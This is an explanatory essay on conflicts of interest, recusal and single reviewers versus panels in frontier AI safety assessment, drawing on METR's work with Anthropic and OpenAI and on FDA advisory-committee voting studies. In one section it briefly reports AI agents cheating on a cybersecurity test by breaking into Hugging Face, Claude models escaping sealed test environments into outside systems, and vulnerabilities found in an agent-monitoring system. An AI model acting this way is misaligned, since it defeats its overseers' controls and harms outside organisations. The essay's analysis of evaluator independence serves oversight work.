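# Conflicts of interest, recusal and the choice between one reviewer and a panel in AI safety assessment

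## Who reviews frontier AI systems, and what makes a reviewer conflicted?

Frontier AI systems are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day, together with the software around them. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, count a system as frontier if its performance is no more than a year behind the state of the art. A handful of developers build such systems, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI. A reviewer is any person or organisation that judges whether a developer's system is safe, or whether the developer's argument for its safety is sound.

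Reviewers check whether a model is good enough at hacking or biology to help a criminal, whether it lies or does things nobody asked of it, and whether the developer's precautions are weaker than the developer claims. Their findings can lead a developer to add safeguards or postpone a release. But many reviewers depend in some way on the company they review, and according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, no law yet requires a developer to admit outside evaluators (the European Union's AI Act only recommends it). This raises the questions of when a reviewer with a tie to the company should step aside and when a panel should replace a single reviewer. Courts, auditors and drug regulators have faced both questions for much longer.

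### The kinds of reviewer

The developer's own risk staff do much of the testing. The Frontier Model Forum, an association of developers, describes a two-stage process. Staff first assess whether a model has crossed a capability threshold, such as being able to give substantial help to someone making a biological weapon. If it has, they test the safeguards and judge whether the remaining risk is low enough to continue training the model or to release it. The results may go into a safety case, a written argument that uses test results and stated assumptions to reach a conclusion about risk. Anthropic periodically publishes such an argument, which it calls a Risk Report.

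Outside evaluators are organisations separate from the developer. CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) names METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), Apollo Research and Transluce, and describes the field as mostly nonprofit. SecureBio, another nonprofit, tests what models can do in biology. Evaluators test models, and some also review safety cases. For example, METR (2026) read an unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 and published an assessment of its argument. An embedded evaluator is an outside evaluator whose staff work inside the developer, with access close to an employee's.

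Only some of the work outsiders do for a developer is a check on the developer. The Forum lists three uses for outside assessors: to confirm the developer's own work, to test the same claims by different methods, and to supply expertise or extra staff. If an outsider designs a specialised test because the developer lacks a virologist, the work may be excellent, but it is not a second opinion.

Commercial auditors sell assessments. They include Faculty, the AI arm of the consultancy Accenture, and Schellman, a cybersecurity assessor. Brundage and colleagues define a frontier AI audit as rigorous outside verification of a developer's safety and security claims, and evaluation of its systems and practices against relevant standards, based on deep access to non-public information. Such an audit covers the whole company, including how it uses unreleased models internally and makes decisions about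 safety.

Government institutes mostly produce test results. The best known is Britain's AI Security Institute, which tests models before and after release. Its staff wrote in an early post, *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, that the science was too young for independent tests to certify a system as safe. In May 2026, the United States government announced that it would evaluate new models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release (CGTN, 2026). Rivals can also test each other's models. OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on one another's public models in 2025, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic and OpenAI Evaluate Safety of Each Other’s AI Models*.

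The developer's executives, and sometimes its board, decide whether to train a system further, use it or release it. A board committee receives reports from staff and outsiders rather than running tests itself, and is supposed to make sure that someone fixes the problems they find.

### Finding facts, weighing them and deciding

Buck, of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, finds it strange that writers on AI auditing so often conflate two jobs. One is generating facts, such as how many hacking tasks a model can solve, and the other is analysing evidence, which means working out what all the available facts imply about risk. He classes the capability tests by METR and the British institute as fact generation, and METR's review of the sabotage report as evidence analysis. He suspects that outsiders will need to generate only a small part of the relevant facts and that the developer will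 report the rest. After both jobs are done, someone weighs the assessment against the downsides of delay and decides what happens to the system.

A conflict of interest does different damage at each stage. During fact-finding, a reviewer who would rather find nothing can choose easy questions, give the model poor tools or stop early. If the tests then miss a dangerous ability, the results look the same as if the model lacked it. But another team can rerun the tests, and the Forum reports that such replication often reveals errors in the original work, so a slanted result has some chance of being discovered.

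Biased weighing of evidence is harder to catch. Honest experts disagree about what a safety case proves, and the Forum concedes that reviews of a whole argument vary with the reviewer's expertise. A reviewer who favours the developer on every doubtful point can therefore seem to be disagreeing honestly. Secrecy makes this bias even harder to detect. Buck uses the term "evidence-laundering", without meaning it as an insult, for a report whose conclusion rests on facts that the report leaves out. Readers can't check the reasoning without those facts, so they have to trust the reviewer, and a tie to the developer gives them less reason to do so.

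The decision to deploy a system is the last chance to correct a mistake before the system is in use. It is also the stage where conflicts of interest are hardest to eliminate entirely, since a chief executive is supposed to care about the company's revenue. Barring everyone with a stake would leave nobody inside the company to decide, so protection has to depend largely on who else must agree.

### The basic terms

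| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict of interest | A tie or stake that one could reasonably expect to sway a reviewer's judgement, whether or not it does | A biologist who owns shares in a developer grades that developer's bioweapons tests |
| Bias | Error that leans in one direction | An evaluator understates risk at every developer that gives it free computing time |
| Noise | Unwanted scatter between reviewers who judge the same case | Five experts read one safety case and put the chance of serious harm anywhere from 1% to 30% |
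| Prejudgement | A verdict that a reviewer reaches before seeing the evidence and will not revise | A panel member says she will vote against release whatever the tests show |
| Disclosure | A statement that tells readers about a tie | An evaluator's report lists the staff who used to work for the developer |
| Recusal | A reviewer's withdrawal from a case because of a conflict or apparent bias | An evaluator whose husband helped train the model hands the review to a colleague |
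| Waiver | A recorded permission, with reasons, for a conflicted reviewer to take part | A former employee of the developer joins a review because nobody else understands the training method, and the evaluator publishes that reason |

By these definitions, a reviewer can judge well despite having a conflict, or be badly biased without having any ties. Disclosing a conflict does not remove it, but it lets readers allow for it. When Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, wrote about who would audit the AI auditors, Fortune printed a note above the article saying that her company provides the services she discusses.

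Bias and noise also require different remedies. Adding reviewers and combining their verdicts reduces noise, because random errors partly cancel out, but it doesn't reduce a bias that all the reviewers share. Removing a conflicted reviewer may reduce bias, but with fewer reviewers, less of the noise cancels out.

### The kinds of tie

- Pay. The developer may pay for the review itself or do other business with the reviewer. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reported both in the case of Accenture and Anthropic.
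- Equity. A reviewer with shares or options gains if a release goes ahead and sells well. Anthropic's own criteria for an independent evaluator, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*, exclude anyone with shares in the company or a financial or operational dependence on it.
- Past or future employment. METR's founder, Beth Barnes, had spent three years at OpenAI, where she told TIME's *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI* she was among its most openly critical employees, so this tie need not pull in the developer's favour. Hope of a future job probably does. Brundage and colleagues want cooling-off periods for moves in both directions.
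- Dependence on access. An evaluator that cannot work without unreleased models has a reason to stay on good terms with whoever supplies them, even if no money changes hands.
- Friendship and family. Evaluators and developers' staff may be partners or housemates, or share an office building.
- Donors' holdings. A nonprofit can refuse all money from developers and still live on grants from someone whose fortune is in a developer's shares.
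- Published opinions. A reviewer may have said in print that AI is likely to cause a catastrophe, or that such fears are silly.

A rule against every one of these would leave very few reviewers. Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, told NPR that the field consists of a few dozen organisations worldwide. Robin Bloomfield, who founded the safety consultancy Adelard and has worked on nuclear safety and AI evaluation, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have had contact with the companies during their careers.

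### Why a firm prior view is not in itself a conflict

Almost anyone competent to review a frontier system already has an opinion about how dangerous AI is. Unlike a shareholding, an opinion does not make the reviewer richer if the verdict goes one way, and evidence can change it.

In a hypothetical case, one reviewer starts out thinking there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and another thinks there is a 2% chance. A test then gives a result that is ten times as likely from a dangerous model as from a safe one. Under Bayes' rule, each should multiply her odds by ten, which takes the first reviewer from 20% to 71% and the second from 2% to 17%. They still disagree, but both have given the test its full weight, and each can explain where she started. A reviewer who has prejudged the case would keep the same estimate whatever the result. A conflicted reviewer who also began at 20%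 might persuade himself that the result is only twice as likely from a dangerous model, and stop at 33%. His starting estimate was reasonable, but he gave the test too little weight, and outsiders can't easily observe that.

The line between a strong opinion and a conflict of interest can blur. Someone who has built a career on predicting disaster, or on mocking those predictions, may lose standing if the verdict contradicts them, which gives them a stake in the outcome. A view can also be so firm that it works like prejudgement. A reviewer who begins 99.9% sure that a model is dangerous, and then sees a result ten times as likely from a safe model, is still 99% sure. It is sensible to ask each reviewer, before the tests run, which results would change her vote. If she can't name any, disclosure won't fix the problem. Opinions also matter when choosing a panel, since three alarmed reviewers,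 or three relaxed ones, may all err in the same direction even if none has a conflict of interest.

### One conflicted member on a panel of three

Suppose Ames, Boyd and Carr review a release and the majority decides. Carr owns shares in the developer. Ames and Boyd each judge correctly 80% of the time, whether the system is safe or unsafe, and they err independently. (Real reviewers read the same documents, so this assumption makes panels look more accurate than they are.) At worst, Carr always votes for release.

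| Who votes | Unsafe systems stopped | Safe systems released |
|---|---|---|
| Ames alone | 80% | 80% |
| Ames, Boyd and an equally good third member with no conflict | 90% | 90% |
| Ames, Boyd and Carr | 64% | 96% |
| Ames and Boyd, with release on a tie | 64% | 96% |
| Ames and Boyd, with no release on a tie | 96% | 64% |

With Carr voting, the panel stops fewer unsafe systems than Ames would alone. Recusing Carr changes nothing if a tied vote means release, because Carr always votes for release anyway. If a tie means no release, Ames and Boyd stop nearly every unsafe system but also hold back more than a third of the safe ones. Only replacing Carr lets the panel stop 90% of unsafe systems and release 90% of safe ones.

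Recusal looks even worse when the conflict is milder. Suppose Carr votes to release every safe system but only half of the unsafe ones. The three reviewers then stop 80% of unsafe systems, while Ames and Boyd alone stop 64% if a tie means release. Carr may also be the only one who understands the biology tests. So whether Carr should step aside depends on who could replace Carr, how many people vote and what happens in a tie.

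### Why the question became urgent in autumn 2026

Until the summer of 2026, independent evaluators were what CNBC called a "relatively sleepy corner" of the AI industry. In June that year, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for mandatory third-party testing and a government agency with the power to block dangerous models, The Decoder reported. The same month, President Trump ordered officials to complete a framework for voluntary reviews of advanced models by 1 August, according to Semafor.

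AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks on their own, were then involved in a series of incidents. Agents at OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had got out of test environments that should have been sealed and into outside organisations' real systems.

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* for slowing AI development, both because of the OpenAI incident and because AI had begun to speed up the building of its own successors. He committed Anthropic to giving embedded evaluators ongoing, employee-like access so that they could verify whether the company keeps to its safety practices, report incidents and help assess how it trains its models. He compared them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. According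 to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that his company would also adopt the approach.

Trump and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI then signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. According to Business Standard's *US AI accord*, each company agreed to control and monitor its models, have an internal team check that the controls work, bring in an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have an independent board committee oversee all of this. The accord does not provide for a common government-appointed auditor or a single testing method.

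By mid-October, six METR employees were working inside Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, while OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its assessors, according to an OpenAI post quoted by CNBC. In November, Amodei (2026) proposed five principles for frontier AI legislation, including embedded evaluators, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*.

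## How closely are today's outside evaluators tied to the companies they assess?

Evaluators depend on developers for access, permission to publish and sometimes money. The strength of each tie varies by evaluator. Most of the public detail is about Anthropic, which announced its terms on 15 October 2026 while OpenAI was still negotiating.

### Anthropic's three tiers of access

Anthropic says it wants to be accountable for its safety decisions but can't publish everything that bears on them. Some of the information would help malicious actors, and some, such as details of training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Its solution, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), is to show the material to evaluators, who then share evidence and reasoned conclusions with the public. How much an evaluator sees and may publish depends on its tier. Reuters described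 the three that Anthropic was developing:

| Tier | What the evaluator sees | What it may publish |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Material for a narrowly scoped investigation | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Second | More information | Its findings, without approval, minus redactions that it can publicly challenge |
| Third (METR) | Roughly what an employee sees | Much the same as in the second tier |

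METR's six embedded staff have Anthropic hardware, office space and about as much access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models' neural networks. Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR may publicly object to a redaction as long as METR doesn't reveal the redacted material. Reuters, in a later version of its story, quoted METR's promise that its report would "openly describe the scope, access, and other limitations of our work".

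SecureBio has far less freedom, because it needs Anthropic's approval to publish. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report, after a pilot review of the previous report. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights afterwards, so SecureBio has an incentive to please the company while it writes the review. This may well not influence the review, but readers who see only an approved text would have trouble telling whether it did.

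Anthropic told Reuters that it keeps the right to comment on and approve reports by new evaluators while they learn how its models operate and establish a working relationship. Newcomers can easily misread internal data, which is a good reason to let the company comment on drafts but a weaker reason to let it block publication.

### Faculty's fee and METR's donors

Faculty, Accenture's AI business, has the closest commercial tie. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Faculty will attack Anthropic's models to find weaknesses, assess whether they behave as intended and test their safeguards. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building up this kind of work. Anthropic pays directly for Accenture's contribution, although CNBC quoted Anthropic as saying that the money should eventually come from "pooled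 or government sources".

Accenture also does other business with Anthropic. Tom's Guide reported that the two have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025. Stanciuc (2026) adds in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that no other organisation has a larger deployment of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. In September, evaluators published an open letter arguing that an embedded evaluator shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developer it assesses. More than 200 researchers signed it, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. Faculty appears to fail that test if its parent company's business counts.

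Anthropic's own criterion, which rules out financial or operational dependence, is easier for Faculty to meet because Accenture is a very large consultancy that would survive losing Anthropic's fees. But a firm can still want to please a client it could survive without. Accenture also helps businesses and governments adopt AI, so a damning report on Claude might upset its customers as well as Anthropic.

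METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its assessments, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. It was unpaid for both its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in at OpenAI and its September evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. It does accept non-cash support, and its *Featured Research* page acknowledges access and tokens (units of model use) from Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI.

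METR could probably afford to buy the tokens. CNBC reported that it raised around $71 million in commitments in six months of 2026, compared with $13.6 million in contributions in all of 2024. But it would still depend on the companies for access to unreleased models and interviews with the people who trained them. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC that independence involves more than payment, because an auditor also has to worry about what happens after an unfavourable report.

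### Who controls what evaluators publish

In September, Amodei said that embedded evaluators should be able to publish their key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" a few days later. Two anonymous sources told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control on 5 October. One of the sources said Anthropic's talks with some evaluators appeared to have moved on by 8 October.

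Both companies objected. Anthropic said the account didn't accurately describe all of its discussions, and that evaluators it had already worked with control their methods, conclusions and choice of what to publish. OpenAI said it wasn't seeking approval over the full text of reports, that it redacts confidential information as standard practice, and that evaluators can disclose whether it made major redactions. Outsiders can't determine what each side asked for in private, but Reuters also saw an existing contract that bars an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the developer's consent.

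The companies fear that embedded evaluators will carry trade secrets to rivals. Two of the precautions under discussion would make evaluators more dependent on the companies. One is to have the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work, which could make staff less candid in interviews, though METR has proposed that developers allow private ones. The other is to stop evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. That would protect secrets but make companies harder to compare, and an evaluator that fell out with its only host would have no other embedded work.

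The Hugging Face investigation shows how a developer can influence a report without dictating its conclusions. METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps in the data. OpenAI redacted non-public information from the report. The researchers also changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, though they said they removed nothing else important to their conclusions. They stood by the findings and praised the access OpenAI eventually gave them. But they also said that worry about deterring developers from inviting evaluators in after serious incidents had shaped their judgement calls in drafting, editing and redacting.

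This admission is better evidence of dependence than anything inferred from personal connections. It shows that two evaluators who took their independence seriously were still thinking about being invited back when they decided how to write the report, though it doesn't show that the report was wrong.

For a report published in May 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let METR test internal models and see non-public evidence. METR wrote a private report for each company. The companies approved which non-public evidence could appear in the public report but had no editorial control over it. For Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary, and METR approved the final text.

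### The redactions of November 2026

From mid-August to late October, METR studied how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. Anthropic gave METR internal data, including benchmark scores for unreleased models, and let it interview the company's researchers. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had been a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to AI.

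Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's report, and METR had the right to reveal whether Anthropic had done so and whether any findings depended heavily on the redacted material. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for them. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. thezvi writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the redactions covered the analysis of bottlenecks, meaning whatever might stop the research from speeding up further. Readers therefore lacked some of the evidence they most needed to judge whether the acceleration would continue.

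Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). "We redacted a lot", he wrote, and he accepted that this made METR's work harder to check. But he argued that explaining exactly what was driving the speed-up would show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks that concern METR. He also said the information was commercially sensitive.

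The safety argument for the redactions is serious, because a method for speeding up AI research can't be taken back once it is public. But the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead over its competitors, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. Outsiders can't tell which passages a disinterested editor would have cut without seeing the missing text.

McCandlish added that this assessment began before the embedded arrangement and is separate from it. Anthropic could redact any non-public information from this assessment, but it promises only narrowly defined redactions for embedded evaluators. The November report is therefore better evidence of how Anthropic used a broad redaction right than of how it will use the narrower one.

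METR corrected Anthropic's public account despite the redactions. In its public August report, Anthropic described the speed-up as significant but short of a doubling. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, in which Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but also considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". It said that the public report understated the acceleration overall.

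METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risks from the company's models of 15 July were low, but considered it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider without access to the private version of the Risk Report would have struggled to make either point with much confidence.

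### Why withheld evidence makes independence more important

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in her own name, had argued for more openness six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026). She thinks it is premature to talk of auditors "verifying" safety claims, because the science of whether humans might lose control of AI is young, there are no settled methods for measuring the risk, and developers' claims are often too vague to prove or disprove. In her view, outside investigators should mainly produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible.

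She gives three reasons. Developers could learn from each other's safety work in enough detail to copy it, scientists outside the companies could join the argument about standards, and everyone could evaluate the evaluators. If investigators examine a company and report only an overall judgement, it is very hard to tell whether they did a good job. If they explain their evidence and methods, other scientists can spot weak work, and a developer will find it harder to get away with hiring a friendly reviewer. Readers would still have to trust the evaluator not to lie, but they could check its judgement on some of the difficult scientific questions themselves.

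Suppose a reader thinks there is a 20% chance that a model is dangerous, and learns only that a reviewer has called it low-risk. If an impartial reviewer would call 90% of safe models and 20% of dangerous ones low-risk, she should lower her estimate to about 5%. If a reviewer who favours the developer would do so for 99% of safe models and 70% of dangerous ones, she should lower it only to about 15%. Without knowing how much the reviewer favours the developer, she can't tell how far to lower her estimate. If she could see and understand the test results, she could form her own estimate, and the reviewer's bias would matter much less.

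With the same numbers, a warning from the reviewer who leans towards the developer would be unusually convincing, because he rarely warns about a safe model. METR's November report contradicted Anthropic's public wording, but it isn't a good example of such a warning, because its finding wasn't clearly against the company's interest. McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, and Amodei had spent nearly two months citing faster AI research as a reason to slow the industry down. So we can learn little from the report about whether METR would publish a finding Anthropic didn't want.

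Cotra accepts that evaluators can't publish everything. In the Hugging Face report, for instance, METR described its methods but did not share its prompts or code. The November report was much less transparent. In a passage that uncutnews.ch's *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran* reproduces in German, METR says that the report doesn't achieve evidence transparency, and that the public therefore has to rely on METR's judgement far more than is ideal. Much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a reviewer's leanings could affect the answer without anyone noticing.

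### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Evaluators also depend on employees who can explain what the data mean. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety staff, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been METR's main technical contact at OpenAI during the Hugging Face investigation, in which Balesni also took part.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him its reason only orally. It cited the way he had communicated with METR but gave no details, he said, although "talking to METR was my job". In the same post, quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), he said he believed the real cause was his repeated warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), Balesni said OpenAI told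 him it no longer trusted him because he had been "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied.

OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", in a statement quoted by Associated Press in *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). It also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, according to thezvi's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*. OpenAI promised to keep bringing in outside evaluators and agreed with the recommendations in the three researchers' open letter, which included continued work with outside researchers.

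The public evidence doesn't settle who is right. OpenAI hasn't said exactly what the three did, and the three have an obvious interest in rejecting its explanation. A developer has to be able to punish real leaks, or it will be more reluctant to let outsiders in. But the dismissals could harm evaluators even if OpenAI had good grounds for them. Employees who don't know which conversation got a colleague fired will probably say less in their own. The three wrote in their letter that messages about the dismissals, inside and outside OpenAI, had frightened their former colleagues. Balesni added that these colleagues worried OpenAI would search their personal phones, though he is the only source for this.

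He and Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the affair to pull back from METR. But METR published further joint work on 22 October. According to its *Updates* page, one METR employee and one Redwood employee spent three weeks testing OpenAI's system for monitoring its agents and found several new vulnerabilities.

### Critics of the evaluators' independence

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, September 2026) raises doubts about METR because it has social ties to Anthropic and Anthropic can revoke its access. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) makes a broader case against the AI Evaluator Forum, the association of twelve organisations that released the open letter and wrote the AEF-1 standard for outside evaluations. Bak-Coleman argues that billionaires invest in AI companies and fund charities, that these charities set up supposedly independent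 evaluators, and that staff move freely among the companies, charities and evaluators. He says much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has funded a lot of work on AI risk.

One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who runs Guidelight, a member of the Forum. Hedley used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics, and later directed the AI programme at Longview Philanthropy, a funder associated with effective altruism. Another is Rajiv Dattani, a board member and former chief operating officer of METR, who was also a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman asks how we would feel if the companies were BP and Shell, and a charity called "Carboniferous Giving" paid for their inspectors.

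The two examples don't carry equal weight. Hedley has worked for a developer, while Dattani's two posts connect one evaluator with another. A tie between evaluators may lead them to make the same mistakes, which would matter if both sat on a panel, but it gives neither a reason to please Anthropic. Bak-Coleman's map of the connections also shows who worked where and who funded whom, and cannot show whether any verdict changed as a result. (He says that he used AI extensively to draw it and asks readers to report errors.)

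He would reply that legitimacy also depends on appearances, and he quotes METR's conflict-of-interest policy in support. The policy requires METR to record the full details of any potential conflicts among the staff on an assessment, along with what those people contributed, and then to ask whether a reasonable outsider would trust the assessment materially less if METR published all this. The test is sensible, and it covers friendships as well as shareholdings. But METR has to guess how an outsider would react, and it can apply the test without publishing the details. A reader who worries about friendships between METR and Anthropic would learn more from the details themselves.

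METR's refusal of payment answers the charge that developers buy its verdicts, but not the objection about donors who hold shares in those developers. Bak-Coleman expects people to reply that some of these billionaires have moved their stakes into charitable vehicles. That may remove the donor's personal profit, but a charity that still holds the shares has less to give away if their price falls. Judging how serious the problem is would require knowing how much of METR's money comes from such donors and whether any of them could withdraw it after an unwelcome report.

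The direction of the donors' influence is also unclear. Someone who gives to METR because he fears an AI catastrophe may prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one, even if he owns shares in the company. Shared donors might therefore make evaluators too pessimistic about AI in general and too lenient with a particular developer.

The criticism that companies can revoke evaluators' access is the hardest to answer. METR tries to show where its conclusions rest on non-public evidence, and its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* includes a statement on redactions. One critical review also doesn't seem to end an evaluator's relationship with a company. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and five months later Anthropic gave METR more access than before. One example isn't enough to tell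 whether METR's verdicts still favour developers.

Anthropic and OpenAI still choose who reviews them. Rumman Chowdhury, a former US science envoy for AI, told Reuters that evaluators know their privileged access "comes at a cost", whether or not anyone says so. Readers can learn from a redaction statement what a developer removed from a report, but not which sentences the evaluator softened in the hope of being invited back.

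## Do conflicts of interest change reviewers' verdicts?

Nobody has measured how much hoping to be invited back changes AI evaluators' conclusions. Drug regulation offers much better data, because public transcripts record how outside advisers to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) vote and which financial ties they disclose. On average, any lean towards the drug company among advisers with ties is small or undetectable. The lean may be much stronger among advisers with close ties to a single company. Experiments on auditors help explain how honest professionals could favour a client without noticing.

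### Votes on FDA advisory committees

The FDA often asks a committee of outside experts whether a drug is safe and effective enough to approve, though it doesn't have to follow their advice. *Financial Conflict of Interest Disclosure* (Lurie et al., 2006) examined the transcripts of 221 meetings from 2001 to 2004. At 73% of them, at least one adviser disclosed a financial conflict, but only 1% of committee members' appearances ended in recusal.

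The researchers then took one yes-or-no question from each of 76 meetings about specific drugs. Committees with more conflicted advisers were no more likely to favour the drug. Removing the conflicted advisers would have made the margin less favourable to the drug at 31 meetings and more favourable at eight, but it wouldn't have reversed any result. The 31-to-eight split is also weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because many of the votes were unanimously in favour, and removing anyone from a unanimous vote shrinks the margin.

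Among advisers at the same meeting, those with ties to a competitor of the drug's maker were 20% more likely than their unconflicted colleagues to vote for the drug, although the competitor would presumably have preferred a rejection. Ties to the maker had no clear effect, but only 11 meetings had usable data on them. Lurie and colleagues suggest that they had too little data, that the FDA may have screened out the people with the most serious ties to the maker, or that taking money from any drug company is a sign of a friendly attitude to the whole industry.

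The FDA argued that advisers with ties to competitors were voting against their own financial interest, so money wasn't swaying them. It commissioned a larger study from a consultancy, *Financial Conflict-of-Interest Disclosure and Voting Patterns at FDA Advisory Committee Meetings* (Ackerley, Eyraud and colleagues, 2009), which applied the same methods to 172 meetings up to early 2008. One of its two tests of individual votes found no statistically significant difference between conflicted and unconflicted advisers for any kind of tie. The other found, as before, that advisers with ties to a competitor backed products more often than their unconflicted colleagues' votes would predict (95 favourable votes, against an expected 82.5), but it found no significant effect of ties to the sponsor. Among non-unanimous votes, removing advisers with sponsor ties made the margin less favourable to the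 product at 19 meetings and more favourable at 18. Removing everyone with a conflict would have changed seven of 139 results. Six of those changes would have made or broken a tie, and the seventh would have turned a 9–6 vote for giving the flu vaccine FluMist to young children into a vote against.

Individual meetings can look much worse. In 2005, a committee considered three COX-2 inhibitor painkillers. Lurie and colleagues recount that 93% of the votes cast by advisers who had taken consulting fees from the makers favoured the drugs, compared with 56% of the other advisers' votes. Without the conflicted advisers, the committee would have recommended taking two of the three drugs off the market. This meeting became famous because the gap was so large, which makes it a poor guide to the average.

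### Ties to one company and ties to several

The earlier studies didn't separate advisers who worked only for the sponsor from those who also worked for its rivals. Pham-Kanter (2014), in *Revisiting financial conflicts of interest in FDA advisory committees*, separated them and used far more data, covering 15,739 votes by 1,379 advisers at 379 meetings between 1997 and 2011. She reports odds ratios. A ratio of 1.49 means that the odds of a vote for the sponsor (the chance of a yes divided by the chance of a no) were 49% higher than for an adviser with no ties.

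| Study | Tie to the sponsor | Tie to a competitor | Ties to both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lurie and colleagues (relative risk) | 0.74, not significant | 1.20, significant | Not reported separately |
| Ackerley and colleagues (relative risk) | 0.85, not significant | 1.13, not significant | Not reported separately |
| Pham-Kanter (odds ratio) | 1.49 if the sponsor only, significant | No detectable bias | 1.16, not significant |

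The kind of tie also mattered. *How Do Financial Conflicts of Interest Affect Voting in FDA Advisory Committees* (The Milbank Quarterly, 2014) reports an odds ratio of 4.97 for a favourable vote among advisers who sat on an advisory board for the sponsor alone. Owning part of the sponsor or giving paid talks for it alone also went with more favourable votes. If an adviser with no ties had a 50% chance of voting yes, these ratios would mean about 60% for the average adviser with ties only to the sponsor, and 83% for one on its advisory board. Carr, the imaginary shareholder in the first section who always votes for release, is therefore much more biased than the average conflicted FDA adviser, but closer to those on the sponsor's advisory board.

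Pham-Kanter's p-values imply a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.8 to 1.8 for advisers with ties to both sides, which includes her estimate for advisers with ties only to the sponsor. Her data therefore don't establish that ties to several companies are harmless, or even that they do less harm than a tie to one. The advisory-board figure is also imprecise, with an interval of roughly 1.6 to 15.

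If the contrast is real, there are at least two possible explanations. Pham-Kanter told Relias Media that people with several ties might depend less on any one company, or might already be different, perhaps more expert or more sceptical. Gaining a second client would make someone more independent only under the first explanation. She also warned that doctors might collect extra ties to disguise a bias.

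Exclusive ties to one company were associated with biased votes at the FDA. This is some reason to worry less about an AI evaluator who works with Anthropic, Google and OpenAI than about one who depends on Anthropic alone. It is also a reason to be wary of the proposal to bar evaluators embedded at one developer from working at another, because that rule would create exclusive ties.

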